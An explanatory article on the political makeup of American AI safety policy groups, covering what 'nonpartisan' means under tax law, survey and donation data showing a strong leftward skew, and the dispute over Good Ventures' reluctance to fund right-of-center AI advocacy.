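# Partisan balance and ideological diversity in AI safety policy communities

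## What does it mean for AI safety policy to be nonpartisan?

AI safety policy is the work of persuading governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or systems that escape human control. In the United States, people who do this work lean well to the left of center, but most of them want the issue to belong to neither party. Funders, policy groups and the conservatives they hope to win over disagree about how compatible that goal is with the field's political makeup, and they often use terms such as "nonpartisan" to mean different things. For example, a group can qualify as nonpartisan under tax law even if nobody on its staff has ever voted Republican.

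### Who works on AI safety policy

The AI safety policy community consists of the funders, think tanks, advocacy groups, fellowships and researchers whose policy work is mainly about severe risks from advanced AI. They concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the few companies that build it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long been the community's largest source of money. Many of its members came to policy from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or from alignment research, the technical study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

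Outsiders easily confuse the AI safety community with neighboring groups. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts American AI politics into six camps. Her AI Safety camp believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. The AI Ethics camp consists of different people, who work mostly on harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. Gage attributes influence to this camp but no election spending.

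The difference between safety and ethics has political consequences. In *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, complained that the left too often conflates extinction risk with concerns about bias, while the right risks dismissing all safety work as "woke AI". This is the impression of a company that was lobbying Republican lawmakers and hoped for public funding for research like its own. But it explains why safety advocates who talk to conservatives are so careful to keep the two subjects separate.

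The industry's lobby is on the other side of the argument over regulation. Gage calls its best-funded part the Tech Right. This group consists of investors and founders who expect AI to bring abundance, think regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and want one federal law to override state laws. They work mainly through Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

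Safety advocates also get money from the AI industry, though. Anthropic, which builds frontier models and competes with OpenAI, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the safety side. According to Gage, employees of both companies have funded another group allied with the nonprofit.

The press often counts money from another camp, Gage's AI Populists, as safety money. This camp, which includes tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, thinks the problem with AI is who controls it. It wants to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. A tracker run by the publication Transformer labels both this camp's committees and the safety camp's "pro-safety", although the safety camp wants both parties to adopt the issue and the Populists want it to belong to Democrats.

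### Four words that people mix up

A *nonpartisan* organization neither belongs to a political party nor works for one. *Bipartisan* usually describes a bill or a vote that members of both major parties support. A *transpartisan* effort brings together people who agree on one issue but keep their opposed politics. For example, a union organizer and an evangelical pastor who vote for different parties might both want limits on chatbots for children. *Ideological diversity* is the range of political and moral outlooks among the people in a community. A group with friends in both parties can still have a narrow range of outlooks among its own members.

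Suppose a think tank in Washington has twelve employees, all Democrats. They give Republican and Democratic offices the same number of briefings with the same slides, and a bill they helped draft has ten Republican sponsors.

The think tank is nonpartisan, because the word concerns what an organization does and for whom. The bill is bipartisan as long as some Democrats sponsor it too; with ten Republicans and nobody else, it would be a Republican bill that Democrats had helped to write. Transpartisan does not fit the think tank, whose staff have no opposed politics to set aside, though it might fit a larger coalition in which the staff and the ten sponsors campaigned together on AI and went on fighting about taxes. The think tank cannot claim ideological diversity in any ordinary sense. (Party registration is admittedly a rough guide to outlook. Twelve Democrats might include a socialist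 and a free-trader, but the range would still stop well short of the country's.)

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "nonpartisan" as a promise of ideological diversity. If all twelve employees of an organization are Democrats, that doesn't show that they work for the Democratic Party. But the director can't answer concerns about the staff's views by listing ten Republican sponsors, since the sponsors didn't help decide which risks to study and which remedies to propose.

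Writers on AI politics do not keep to these definitions. Gage calls the Public First network's 2026 election spending "transpartisan" because the network backed Democrats through one committee, Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through another, Defending Our Values. By the stricter definition, that spending was bipartisan, because the donors supported candidates of both parties, who did not have to meet or agree with each other.

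### What the law asks for

American law defines nonpartisanship more narrowly, in terms of candidates for office, and what a group may do in an election depends on its legal form. Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity may not take part, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against a candidate. It may register voters or hold public forums if it favors no one, and it may lobby for legislation only as an insubstantial part of its work. The IRS allows an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) to lobby as its primary activity and to do some campaigning, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. A super PAC exists to influence elections. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, it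 may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees to finance independent spending. The commission's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* explains that this spending may not be coordinated with a candidate, a campaign or a party.

Because of these limits, one political network often has several legal entities. Donors who want research, lobbying and election advertisements cannot fund all three through the same charity, but they can fund a think tank, an advocacy group and a super PAC. The word "nonpartisan" on the think tank's website applies only to the think tank, not to the other two groups.

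None of these rules restricts employees' private political activity. The clearest official source on this is *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), in which the IRS applied the ban on campaigning to 21 hypothetical situations. In one, the chief executive of a charitable hospital endorses a candidate, whose campaign prints the endorsement in a newspaper advertisement with the executive's name and title. The hospital has not broken the rule, because it did not pay for the advertisement and the executive spoke in a personal capacity. In another, a university president endorses a candidate in his regular column in the alumni newsletter. Although he pays for that part of the newsletter himself, the university has broken the rule because the newsletter is its official publication.

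A third situation is closer to the work of an issue group. An environmental charity phones voters shortly before an election in which the challenger is attacking the incumbent's environmental record. Its callers ask for voters' views on the environment, politely end the call with those who side with the incumbent, and offer those who side with the challenger a ride to the polls. The IRS counts this as campaigning.

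So the test is what the organization does with its name, money and events. All twelve employees of the invented think tank could spend their weekends canvassing for Democrats and endorse them under their own names, and the think tank would keep its tax exemption as long as they kept this out of its publications, meetings and official accounts. The National Law Review's *Nonprofits in Election Season*, a legal guide for the 2026 campaign, says that a charity's executive director may personally endorse a candidate, but warns that personal statements are often hard to separate from official ones. Charities may also take positions on issues that divide the candidates, so the think tank could keep supporting its AI bill while one party's nominee was campaigning against the bill, as long as it avoided any message that favored or opposed the nominee.

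The ban on campaigning by charities remained in force through the 2026 elections, despite a challenge from two churches and two religious nonprofits. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026) describes how the government, under President Trump, joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to stop the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches. The court dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, and the plaintiffs appealed. Even if the court had granted the request, the rules for AI think tanks would not have changed.

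A charity that calls itself nonpartisan may therefore be describing little more than its tax status. The description can be true even if almost none of its staff are conservative. In AE Studio's 2024 survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers, fewer than 2 percent of respondents called themselves conservative.

### An older habit of avoiding party politics

Many members of the AI safety community picked up a distaste for party politics from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), long before the community had lobbyists or lawyers. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote it for people who wanted to learn to reason better. His essays became the founding texts of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and this one's title became a stock phrase there.

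Yudkowsky argued that people reason badly about politics because they evolved in small groups where being on the losing side of a political argument could be fatal. Once they have picked a side, "arguments are soldiers": they feel bound to support every argument for it, and conceding a point feels like treachery. People who weigh evidence calmly at work stop doing so when political parties have taken positions on a question. He therefore advised against using examples from current politics to teach science or reasoning, and suggested that people making a point about politics itself use a historical example such as Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

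Yudkowsky's main illustration comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers used a standard puzzle about reasoning from rules that have exceptions: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both, so was Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky asked what anyone gained by choosing that example. He thought it distracted students from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses and put them off the field.

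The essay claims less than its title suggests. Yudkowsky called politics an important domain in which individuals should apply their reason, and wrote that he was not urging anyone to be apolitical or to adopt a neutral point of view. He objected to gratuitous political digs. He wrote that someone whose subject is the attempts to ban evolution from schools should discuss them but not blame the whole Republican Party, because some readers may be Republicans and may see the culprits as a few rogues. He added in a footnote that he was neither a Republican nor a Democrat. He offered no studies to support his evolutionary story, which he treated as obvious. The essay is best read as advice on how to keep a mixed audience listening. It doesn't address whether an advocacy group should hire conservatives, brief Republican senators or pay for campaign advertisements.

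Some forum readers took the title as a reason to keep political argument off the site, while others strongly opposed such a ban. A third group took "politics" to mean loyalty to a party or camp, which left them free to argue about political principles. In 2024, AE Studio repeated the phrase in a post about its pitches to Republican lawmakers, to remind people who care about alignment that they must plan for a Trump presidency whatever they think of him.

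### Who held power from 2021 to 2026

The arguments about which party to court depend heavily on which party was governing when somebody made them.

| Period | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Democratic | Democratic |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Republican | Democratic |
| January 2025 to the end of 2026 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Republican | Republican |

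Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2021 (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026) and lost the House two years later. In 2024 Trump won back the presidency, and Republicans took the Senate and kept the House. Their majorities were thin, at 53 to 47 in the Senate and, just before the 2026 midterms, 218 to 212 in the House (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026).

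Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but the new members take their seats only in January 2027, so Republicans still held the presidency and both chambers at the end of the year. After that, the two parties will need each other to pass laws, because Trump keeps his veto and, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points out, almost any bill the new Congress passes will need his support.

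## How do people in AI safety lean politically?

There is no published survey of the political views of people who work on AI safety policy. The best evidence comes from groups that overlap with them. In surveys, few effective altruists, alignment researchers or LessWrong readers describe themselves as conservative, and employees of AI companies who donate to candidates give almost entirely to Democrats. None of these groups is a good sample of policy staff, though, and the survey figures depend heavily on who responded and which answers they could choose from.

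### Effective altruists

The largest dataset is the EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities runs every year or two among members of the effective altruism movement. In the 2024 edition, which had 2,078 respondents, 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center left, 11.9 percent in the center and 4.5 percent on the right or center right. Another 7.3 percent chose a separate "libertarian" option.

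The respondents volunteered, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed members of the movement were less likely to take part. It cannot check how representative the respondents are, because nobody knows the movement's true makeup. The survey also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare and have no connection with AI.

Rethink Priorities has data on political orientation going back to 2014, except for 2020. Over the decade the center-left share grew steadily, while the libertarian share fell and then stabilized. Between 2022 and 2024 the share of respondents who called themselves simply "left" fell by more than a quarter. The number of respondents also fell by about 40 percent, which led some members to suspect that the left had quit the movement after its scandals.

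Rethink Priorities tested this by matching people who had logged in or given the same email address in both years. Of the 228 people who chose "left" in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 154 stayed there and 61 moved to the center left. Of the 292 who chose "center left" in 2022, 246 stayed and 32 moved to the center. Much of the change therefore came from people who remained in the movement and chose a more centrist label. Only three of these 520 people moved to the center right, and none moved to the right.

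### Alignment researchers, LessWrong readers and policy staff

Alignment researchers lean left, but less heavily than effective altruists. In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 55 percent of the researchers and 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

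AE Studio found almost all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Alignment researchers who never read those forums probably missed the survey, and they may well have different politics. Still, the respondents included people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several nonprofits, and 18 percent of the researchers said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. The four conservatives were about 3 percent of the researchers, and replies from four more conservatives would have roughly doubled that share. The survey is also more than two years old and predates Trump's return to office. There appears to be no newer survey of alignment researchers' politics.

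LessWrong's readers are further from the usual left-right pattern. In the site's 2022 census, *2022 Survey Results*, 34 percent of respondents called themselves libertarian, 27 percent liberal and 16 percent social democratic. Of about 165 respondents, only three chose "conservative" and three chose "reactionary". A year later, liberals had overtaken libertarians by 32 percent to 25 percent, and social democrats had reached 22 percent. Changes of this size between small groups of volunteers are hard to interpret. Most respondents also do not work on AI, which 18 percent gave as their profession in 2022.

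No figures exist on the political leanings of AI governance staff, who write policy papers, brief officials and lobby for bills. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, some of whom worked on governance. Nineteen replied, but the questions were about talent, infrastructure and the field's relationship with effective altruism. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project to chart the people and groups who could shape American AI policy, says that no public resource shows where these people and groups stand even on AI issues.

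Part of this gap would not be hard to fill. Rethink Priorities asks respondents about their careers as well as their politics, so it could report the political views of those who work in government and policy. Until someone publishes such a breakdown, any percentage for the AI safety policy community is extrapolated from related groups. Policy staff could well be less lopsided than effective altruists in general, since their employers have a reason to look for people who can talk to Republicans. They could also be more lopsided, because alignment research attracts some engineers with little interest in progressive causes and policy work may attract fewer of them.

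### How the skew compares with the American public

The United States has many conservatives, so a community with few of them does not simply reflect the national population. In November and December 2024, YouGov asked 3,288 adult citizens for its *Political Viewpoint* poll to describe their political viewpoint on a seven-point scale from "far left" to "far right". In total, 26 percent chose one of the three options on the left and 34 percent chose one of the three on the right. Another 24 percent chose the center, and 15 percent were not sure.

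In the EA Survey, 70 percent of respondents leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right, a ratio of nearly 16 to one. Among American adults, 26 percent were on the left and 34 percent on the right, or about three to four. The ratio in the EA Survey is therefore about 20 times as high. Even people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, were less one-sided than the EA Survey respondents, with 61 percent placing themselves on the left and 10 percent on the right, a ratio of about six to one.

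This comparison has several flaws, which don't all bias it in the same direction. YouGov weighted its sample to match the adult population, while Rethink Priorities reported the answers of whoever volunteered. YouGov also did not offer "libertarian" as an option, so American libertarians had to place themselves somewhere on the scale, and many would have chosen the right. Counting every libertarian in the EA Survey as right-leaning cuts its ratio to about six to one, the same as among Harris voters. This overcorrects, since some libertarians would place themselves in the center or on the left.

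The EA Survey also includes many people from other countries, where political labels mean different things. A Dutch voter, for example, may regard the Democrats as centrists. But the leftward skew is larger among Americans alone. In an earlier edition of the survey, 77 percent of American respondents leaned left and 2.1 percent leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to one.

The comparison is much weaker for AE Studio's data, because YouGov's scale does not include "progressive" or "conservative". Only 41 percent of Americans told YouGov that "liberal" always means someone on the left. Whatever the exact ratios, no reasonable adjustment brings effective altruists near the American average.

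### What employees of AI companies give

Political donations are a second kind of evidence, and American campaigns have to report their donors' names and employers. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both Democrats running for Congress, received the most from Anthropic employees. Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener led the campaign for California's SB 53, two laws that require frontier AI developers to be more open about safety.

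Transformer does not break these donations down by party. However, Transformer's *Anthropic*, a more recent page of the publication's donation tracker, lists $5.29 million in gifts from the company's employees by recipient. Sorting the recipients by party gives this picture:

| Where Anthropic employees' money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that support or plan to support both parties (Public First, AnthroPAC) | $3.51 million | 66% |
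| Democratic candidates and committees that support only Democrats | $1.67 million | 32% |
| A committee that supports only Republicans (Defending Our Values) | $105,000 | 2% |
| Republican candidates | $0 | 0% |

Of the money that clearly favored one party, 94 percent went to the Democratic side. All seven candidates on the list are Democrats. The Republican side received two gifts. The larger, $100,000, came from Jan Leike, who runs one of Anthropic's alignment teams and gave the same amount to a committee for Democrats. Some of the money in the first row also leaned Democratic. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First had sent $740,000 to its Democratic partner committee and $300,000 to its Republican one.

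The tracker covers only races and committees connected with AI, so a donation to a Republican in some other race would not show up. That can't fully explain the zero in the table, because the tracker does include Republicans. Google employees gave $18,500 to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom safety-side money also supported. About 7 percent of the Google employee donations that Transformer tracked went to Republicans.

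Still, donors are a poor guide to what a company's staff think, let alone what the policy community thinks, partly because there are so few of them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores and 34 who gave to Wiener in filings from January 2025 to June 2026. At OpenAI the numbers were 16 and 17. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told the site that these are workers with strong opinions, money to spare and presumably secure jobs. An engineer who votes Republican but doesn't want a public record linking their name and employer to a donation won't appear in the data.

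The choice of candidates is also better evidence of the donors' views on AI than of their party. Bores was running against other Democrats in a primary for a seat that was almost certain to go to a Democrat, so a Republican who cared mainly about AI regulation had as much reason to support him as anyone. The donations are good evidence that some employees will spend money to support AI regulation, but weaker evidence of what they think about taxes or abortion.

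Totals can mislead even more, because one rich donor can outweigh everyone else. An earlier page of the tracker, Transformer's *OpenAI*, lists $12.6 million in employee donations, more than 99 percent of which went to Leading the Future, the industry's political network. That entire share came from a single $12.5 million gift by Greg Brockman, the company's president, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff as a whole oppose AI regulation. The other 38 donations on the page went to Democrats, nearly all of them to Bores and Wiener.

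The records also have smaller flaws. The tracker assigns donors to companies by the employer listed in the filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, and the filings are sometimes out of date. One person was still listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations after leaving for Anthropic. Campaigns also don't have to itemize donors who have given less than $200 in total, so the data miss small donors.

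Technology workers in general gave mostly to Democrats long before AI became an election issue. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found that 15 percent of donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta for the 2022 midterms went to Republicans, more than in the two previous election cycles. Part of the Democratic tilt at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably comes from the industry rather than from AI safety.

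### Why are there so few conservatives?

Effective altruists usually start with demographics when explaining why their movement leans left. They are young, with a median age of 31, and well educated. Nearly 30 percent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Many live in and around San Francisco. Young people, graduates and city dwellers lean left, so demographics alone may explain the community's politics.

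Age, education and location could explain why people in AI safety lean left, but not why they lean so far. In YouGov's poll, 28 percent of Americans under 30 were on the left and 21 percent on the right, a ratio of 1.3 to one. Among those aged 30 to 44, the right was ahead. Rethink Priorities cited figures of 36 percent liberal and 27 percent conservative for Americans with postgraduate degrees, also a ratio of 1.3 to one. YouGov has no figures for cities, but in the West, the region that includes San Francisco, the left led by 31 percent to 29 percent.

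If these three effects are independent and multiply, the ratio for young postgraduates in the West should be a little over three to one. The national ratio is about 0.76 to one. Youth and a postgraduate degree each raise it by a factor of about 1.7, and living in the West raises it by about 1.4. This estimate is rough and mixes two sets of labels, and the true ratio for young postgraduates in San Francisco is surely higher, because the West also includes Utah and Wyoming. But the ratio among American respondents to the EA Survey was 37 to one. Demographics would have to matter several times as much as they seem to in order to explain that gap.

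Academic recruitment probably explains some of the rest. Effective altruism grew through student groups and outreach at leading universities, where conservatives are scarce. Rethink Priorities thinks this outreach partly explains why so many respondents attended Oxford, Cambridge or Harvard. But campus groups can't be the only route into the movement, because most respondents did not attend a top-25 university, and the median age at which respondents first got involved was 24, when most students have finished their first degree. Among newer members, the average age of joining is about 28.

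Conservatives are also less likely to have heard of the movement in the first place. In a separate survey of the public, Rethink Priorities found that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had come across effective altruism. If people of both parties were equally likely to join once they had heard of it, that would double the ratio. (Some of the doubling would count the same thing twice, since young graduates are more likely to hear about effective altruism and also more likely to be Democrats.)

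Secularism and moral outlook are harder to test. Effective altruists try to help strangers abroad, animals and future generations on equal terms, and they draw mostly on secular philosophy. People who believe charity begins with family, church and country may find this unappealing. AE Studio's results partly fit that account. Both of its samples placed little value on tradition, and the effective altruists valued compassion more than the alignment researchers did and were also more progressive. The EA Survey omitted its religion question in 2024 to save space, and no published analysis shows how much of the political skew would remain among equally secular people.

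The moral explanation also fits malaria charities better than AI safety. An AI system that killed everyone would kill a conservative's family and neighbors as well as strangers abroad, so people don't need an unusually wide moral circle to worry about it. One might even expect religious conservatives to distrust AI and the companies that build it more than most people do. The shortage of conservatives in AI safety may therefore stem partly from effective altruism, which recruited people for other causes before many of them turned to AI.

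The most contentious explanation is that the community puts conservatives off. Some right-leaning members point out that many effective altruists would take a similar scarcity of women or of a racial group as a sign of discrimination and try to fix it, yet tend to explain the absence of conservatives by conservatives' own preferences. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats one kind of gap as proof of bias and another as harmless, but it doesn't show that hostility is the cause. A gap can have several causes, and nobody has measured how often conservatives apply for jobs in AI safety, how often they get them, or how their colleagues treat them.

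A skew can also keep itself going without any hostility. People like to join groups where they expect to find others like themselves. A conservative who visits a meeting where everyone else is on the left may decide it isn't the place for him, even if they were all friendly, and the next conservative has the same experience. If so, the original causes of the skew may have disappeared years ago. Rethink Priorities has suggested testing part of this idea by showing people one description of the movement in which all the members are liberals and another in which they are politically mixed, to see whether the second makes conservatives more interested.

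Finally, conservatives may join and then leave. Matched data from the EA Survey offer weak support for this. Rethink Priorities tried to trace 79 people who had described themselves as right or center right in 2022, and could not find 67 of them (85 percent) in the 2024 survey. The rate was 77 percent for the left and 73 percent for the center left. At the left's rate, about 61 of the 79 would have been missing, a difference of six people. Some of the missing people may have stayed in the movement but skipped the survey or used a new email address.

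Departures after 2022 cannot have created the skew, because it already existed. The same 2022 group included more than 2,000 people on the left and center left. Departures could explain the imbalance only if conservatives had once been common in the movement. Surveys since 2014 show no sign of that, although they do show that libertarians were once more numerous. Too few conservatives seem to have joined in the first place, so an organization that wants more of them will probably gain more by changing where it recruits than by trying to keep the few it has.

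### What a left-right scale leaves out

Two people who both choose "center left" can disagree about most economic policy. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 10,357 American adults 30 questions about government, the economy, immigration and other subjects, and used a statistical method to sort them into nine political groups. Nobody has done anything similar for people in AI safety. Rethink Priorities has considered asking more detailed political questions, but its main survey has limited space, and it wants to keep the existing question to compare results across years.

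Effective altruists who write about their movement's politics describe an outlook that is unusual on the left. They say that most members like markets and free trade, would rather tax carbon than ban gasoline cars, and want to lower rents by letting developers build more housing. By their account, members also prefer small, reversible reforms designed by experts to mass movements, and tend to think that people disagree about policy because they have different beliefs about the facts. Some also argue that young professionals in big cities call themselves "left" mainly to show which social group they belong to, and that the same views would once have suited a moderate Republican. These are insiders' impressions, and no survey has tested them. If they are right, a pro-business Republican might agree with the typical effective altruist on more issues than the label "left" suggests.

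The evidence for a libertarian strand is better. LessWrong's readers include a large libertarian minority. AE Studio also measured how much weight its respondents gave to liberty in moral judgments. Their scores were spread widely around the middle of the scale, with alignment researchers leaning toward liberty and effective altruists leaning away from it. That may help explain why fewer of the researchers called themselves progressive.

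Libertarians may share a Republican senator's suspicion of regulators, but they are not a substitute for conservatives, because many of them disagree with religious conservatives about family and faith, and with populists about trade and immigration. The 2022 LessWrong census had 56 libertarians and three conservatives. People in AI safety probably disagree with one another about economics more than a left-right scale can show, but the surveys provide no evidence that the same is true of religion and tradition.

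## How do funders handle political balance?

Good Ventures, the largest AI safety donor, was for years unwilling to fund some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, although its adviser, Coefficient Giving, considers work with conservatives urgent. This became public in 2024, during an argument about whether the donor's preferences were pushing the field to the left. Good Ventures has since relaxed its position. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, has tried asking separate panels of evaluators to defend values associated with the left or the right.

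### How a grant gets from adviser to donor

Good Ventures gives its money away mainly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker finds a promising group or receives an application, then investigates it. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a Coefficient Giving job advertisement from July 2026, describes an investigation as a practical research project on whether a project deserves funding, and how much. If the grantmaker concludes that it does, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a donor, who decides whether to make it and pays.

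Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, says that for years Good Ventures rejected almost nothing that Open Philanthropy recommended. So people got used to saying that Open Philanthropy "funded" a group when the money came from Good Ventures.

That changed in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and stopped expanding into new ones by default. The adviser had to find other donors for some of the projects it liked. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the adviser's work on AI governance, said it regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists. They turned down most of its recommendations, but he said the groups it recommended often found a donor eventually.

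Dustin Moskovitz publicly explained the withdrawal. He had enough money, but grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He no longer wanted to accept those burdens for work he had little conviction about, and he hoped other donors would take it over. He said one burden he did accept was his anxiety about retribution for his "national political work" that year.

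A donor's limits also affect groups that never ask for a politically risky grant. Suppose a think tank gets $4 million of its $5 million budget from one donor, and a second donor offers $500,000 for a new program run by conservatives. If the director thinks there is a one in five chance that the program will drive away the main donor, the expected loss is $800,000, and a director considering only money should decline. Accepting makes financial sense only if the risk is below one in eight. If the main donor gave just $1 million, that threshold would rise to one in two.

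If a donor never says where its limits are, each grantee's director has to act on a guess, which may be wrong. Cautious grantees will avoid some work that the donor would have accepted.

### The dispute over right-of-center grants

Habryka started the argument soon after the 2024 withdrawal. He wrote that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center" in policy work. He blamed this on Moskovitz, whom he described as very active in the Democratic Party and unwilling to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. Habryka worried mainly about polarization, because groups that depended on this money might lose all of it if they worked with the right, and so would avoid doing so.

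When a reader asked for examples, Habryka narrowed the claim. He accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people in congressional offices of both parties. He thought many of its staff would love to fund more groups on the right. But he believed the donor might stop funding a bipartisan program if it became publicly linked with the right, though not if it became linked with the left. Such a link could form, for example, if a former fellow rose to prominence as a Republican.

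Another commenter objected less to Open Philanthropy's caution in general but agreed that many of its "bipartisan" grantees were left-wing in practice. This commenter suggested asking what percentage of any new bipartisan initiative's staff is Republican.

Others looked for counterexamples and found grants to a Norwegian think tank that worked with conservative lawmakers on foreign aid, to the Niskanen Center for its work on immigration, and, in 2021, to a branch of the American Conservative Union for criminal justice reform. None of these grants concerned AI. Habryka pointed out that he had been talking about American politics, and that "right of center" means something quite different in Norway.

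Muehlhauser, who gave the fullest reply, wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI is not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He added that most people in AI governance were personally left of center and had left-of-center contacts. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders.

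After a reader pointed out that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them, he confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy, thought they might shift, and said they were very different from what Habryka had described.

He also didn't think this should change many people's plans, because in his view the field was short of good right-of-center projects, not money. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, maybe tens of millions, but his team had been looking for years and had found only a few projects that seemed good enough.

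Habryka answered that the incentive against working with the right remained. If Good Ventures would not fund a project and the other donors rejected most of what they saw, the project's founder had a worse chance of getting funded than someone with a politically safer idea. He guessed that Good Ventures would keep supplying at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. He also doubted that good projects were so scarce, and suspected that Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could run them.

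Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser added that his team had consistently managed to find funding for work with the right. Good Ventures itself funded many groups that dealt with Republicans, and he expected those groups to do more of it now that Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress.

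On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". Good Ventures would consider them case by case, though Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer guidelines later. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change, because it was increasingly working with other donors.

### Who was right?

Habryka's original claim was too broad. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank, for research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures lists the same grant on its website, so it was probably the donor. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $423,500 for the think tank but called it an "exit grant", meaning a funder's last payment to a group it is about to stop supporting. This fits Habryka's account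 of a donor backing away from the right, but funders drop grantees for many other reasons.

Habryka was right that a restriction existed. Muehlhauser's admission is strong evidence because he worked for the adviser and had good reason to play the matter down. It also shows that Habryka had blamed the wrong organization, since the donor had set the limit and the adviser was looking for ways around it. It is much harder to say how far the restriction went. Habryka relied on hearsay, and he had a grievance because Lightcone had lost its funding from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser knew the facts but disclosed the restriction only when asked.

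The public record of grants can't settle the question. One participant asked a language model to search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for right-of-center political groups in the United States, and came away believing that there were no public counterexamples to Habryka's claim. But there would be no such grants under either side's explanation, whether Good Ventures refused to make them or hardly anyone on the right proposed a good project. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many right-of-center groups applied, how many of them the adviser's staff wanted to fund, and how many of those the donor turned down.

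Muehlhauser's argument that good projects are scarce has a similar weakness, because the number of good proposals depends partly on what people expect donors to fund. A Senate aide who believes the largest donor won't fund conservatives will probably not quit a secure job to found an AI think tank. Grantmakers then see few proposals and conclude that money isn't the obstacle. But there were so few conservatives in AI safety to begin with that there might have been few proposals even if Good Ventures had welcomed them. Both men could be right, because the next good right-of-center project might well have found a donor, and there might still have been more such projects if Good Ventures had been open to them.

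Habryka's estimate of 95 percent is easier to check. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied roughly 80 percent. The other donors' total had more than doubled in a year, so in 2024 it was probably no more than about $100 million out of $650 million, which puts Good Ventures' share that year at about 85 percent or higher. Habryka may have been close for 2024, especially since he wanted to exclude money that other donors would have given without advice, but his forecast was wrong for 2025. These totals also include money for malaria, farm animals and other causes, so the share for AI policy could be quite different.

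The participants also disagreed about why Good Ventures was reluctant. One suspected that Moskovitz wanted to protect his influence among Democrats. Another thought that he objected to racist views in some rationalist circles, not to conservatives as such. The difference matters to a think tank that wants his money, because an objection to racism wouldn't apply to a conservative group that writes about export controls on AI chips, but the same group could be a problem for him if he is worried about his standing with Democrats, even if its work is respectable.

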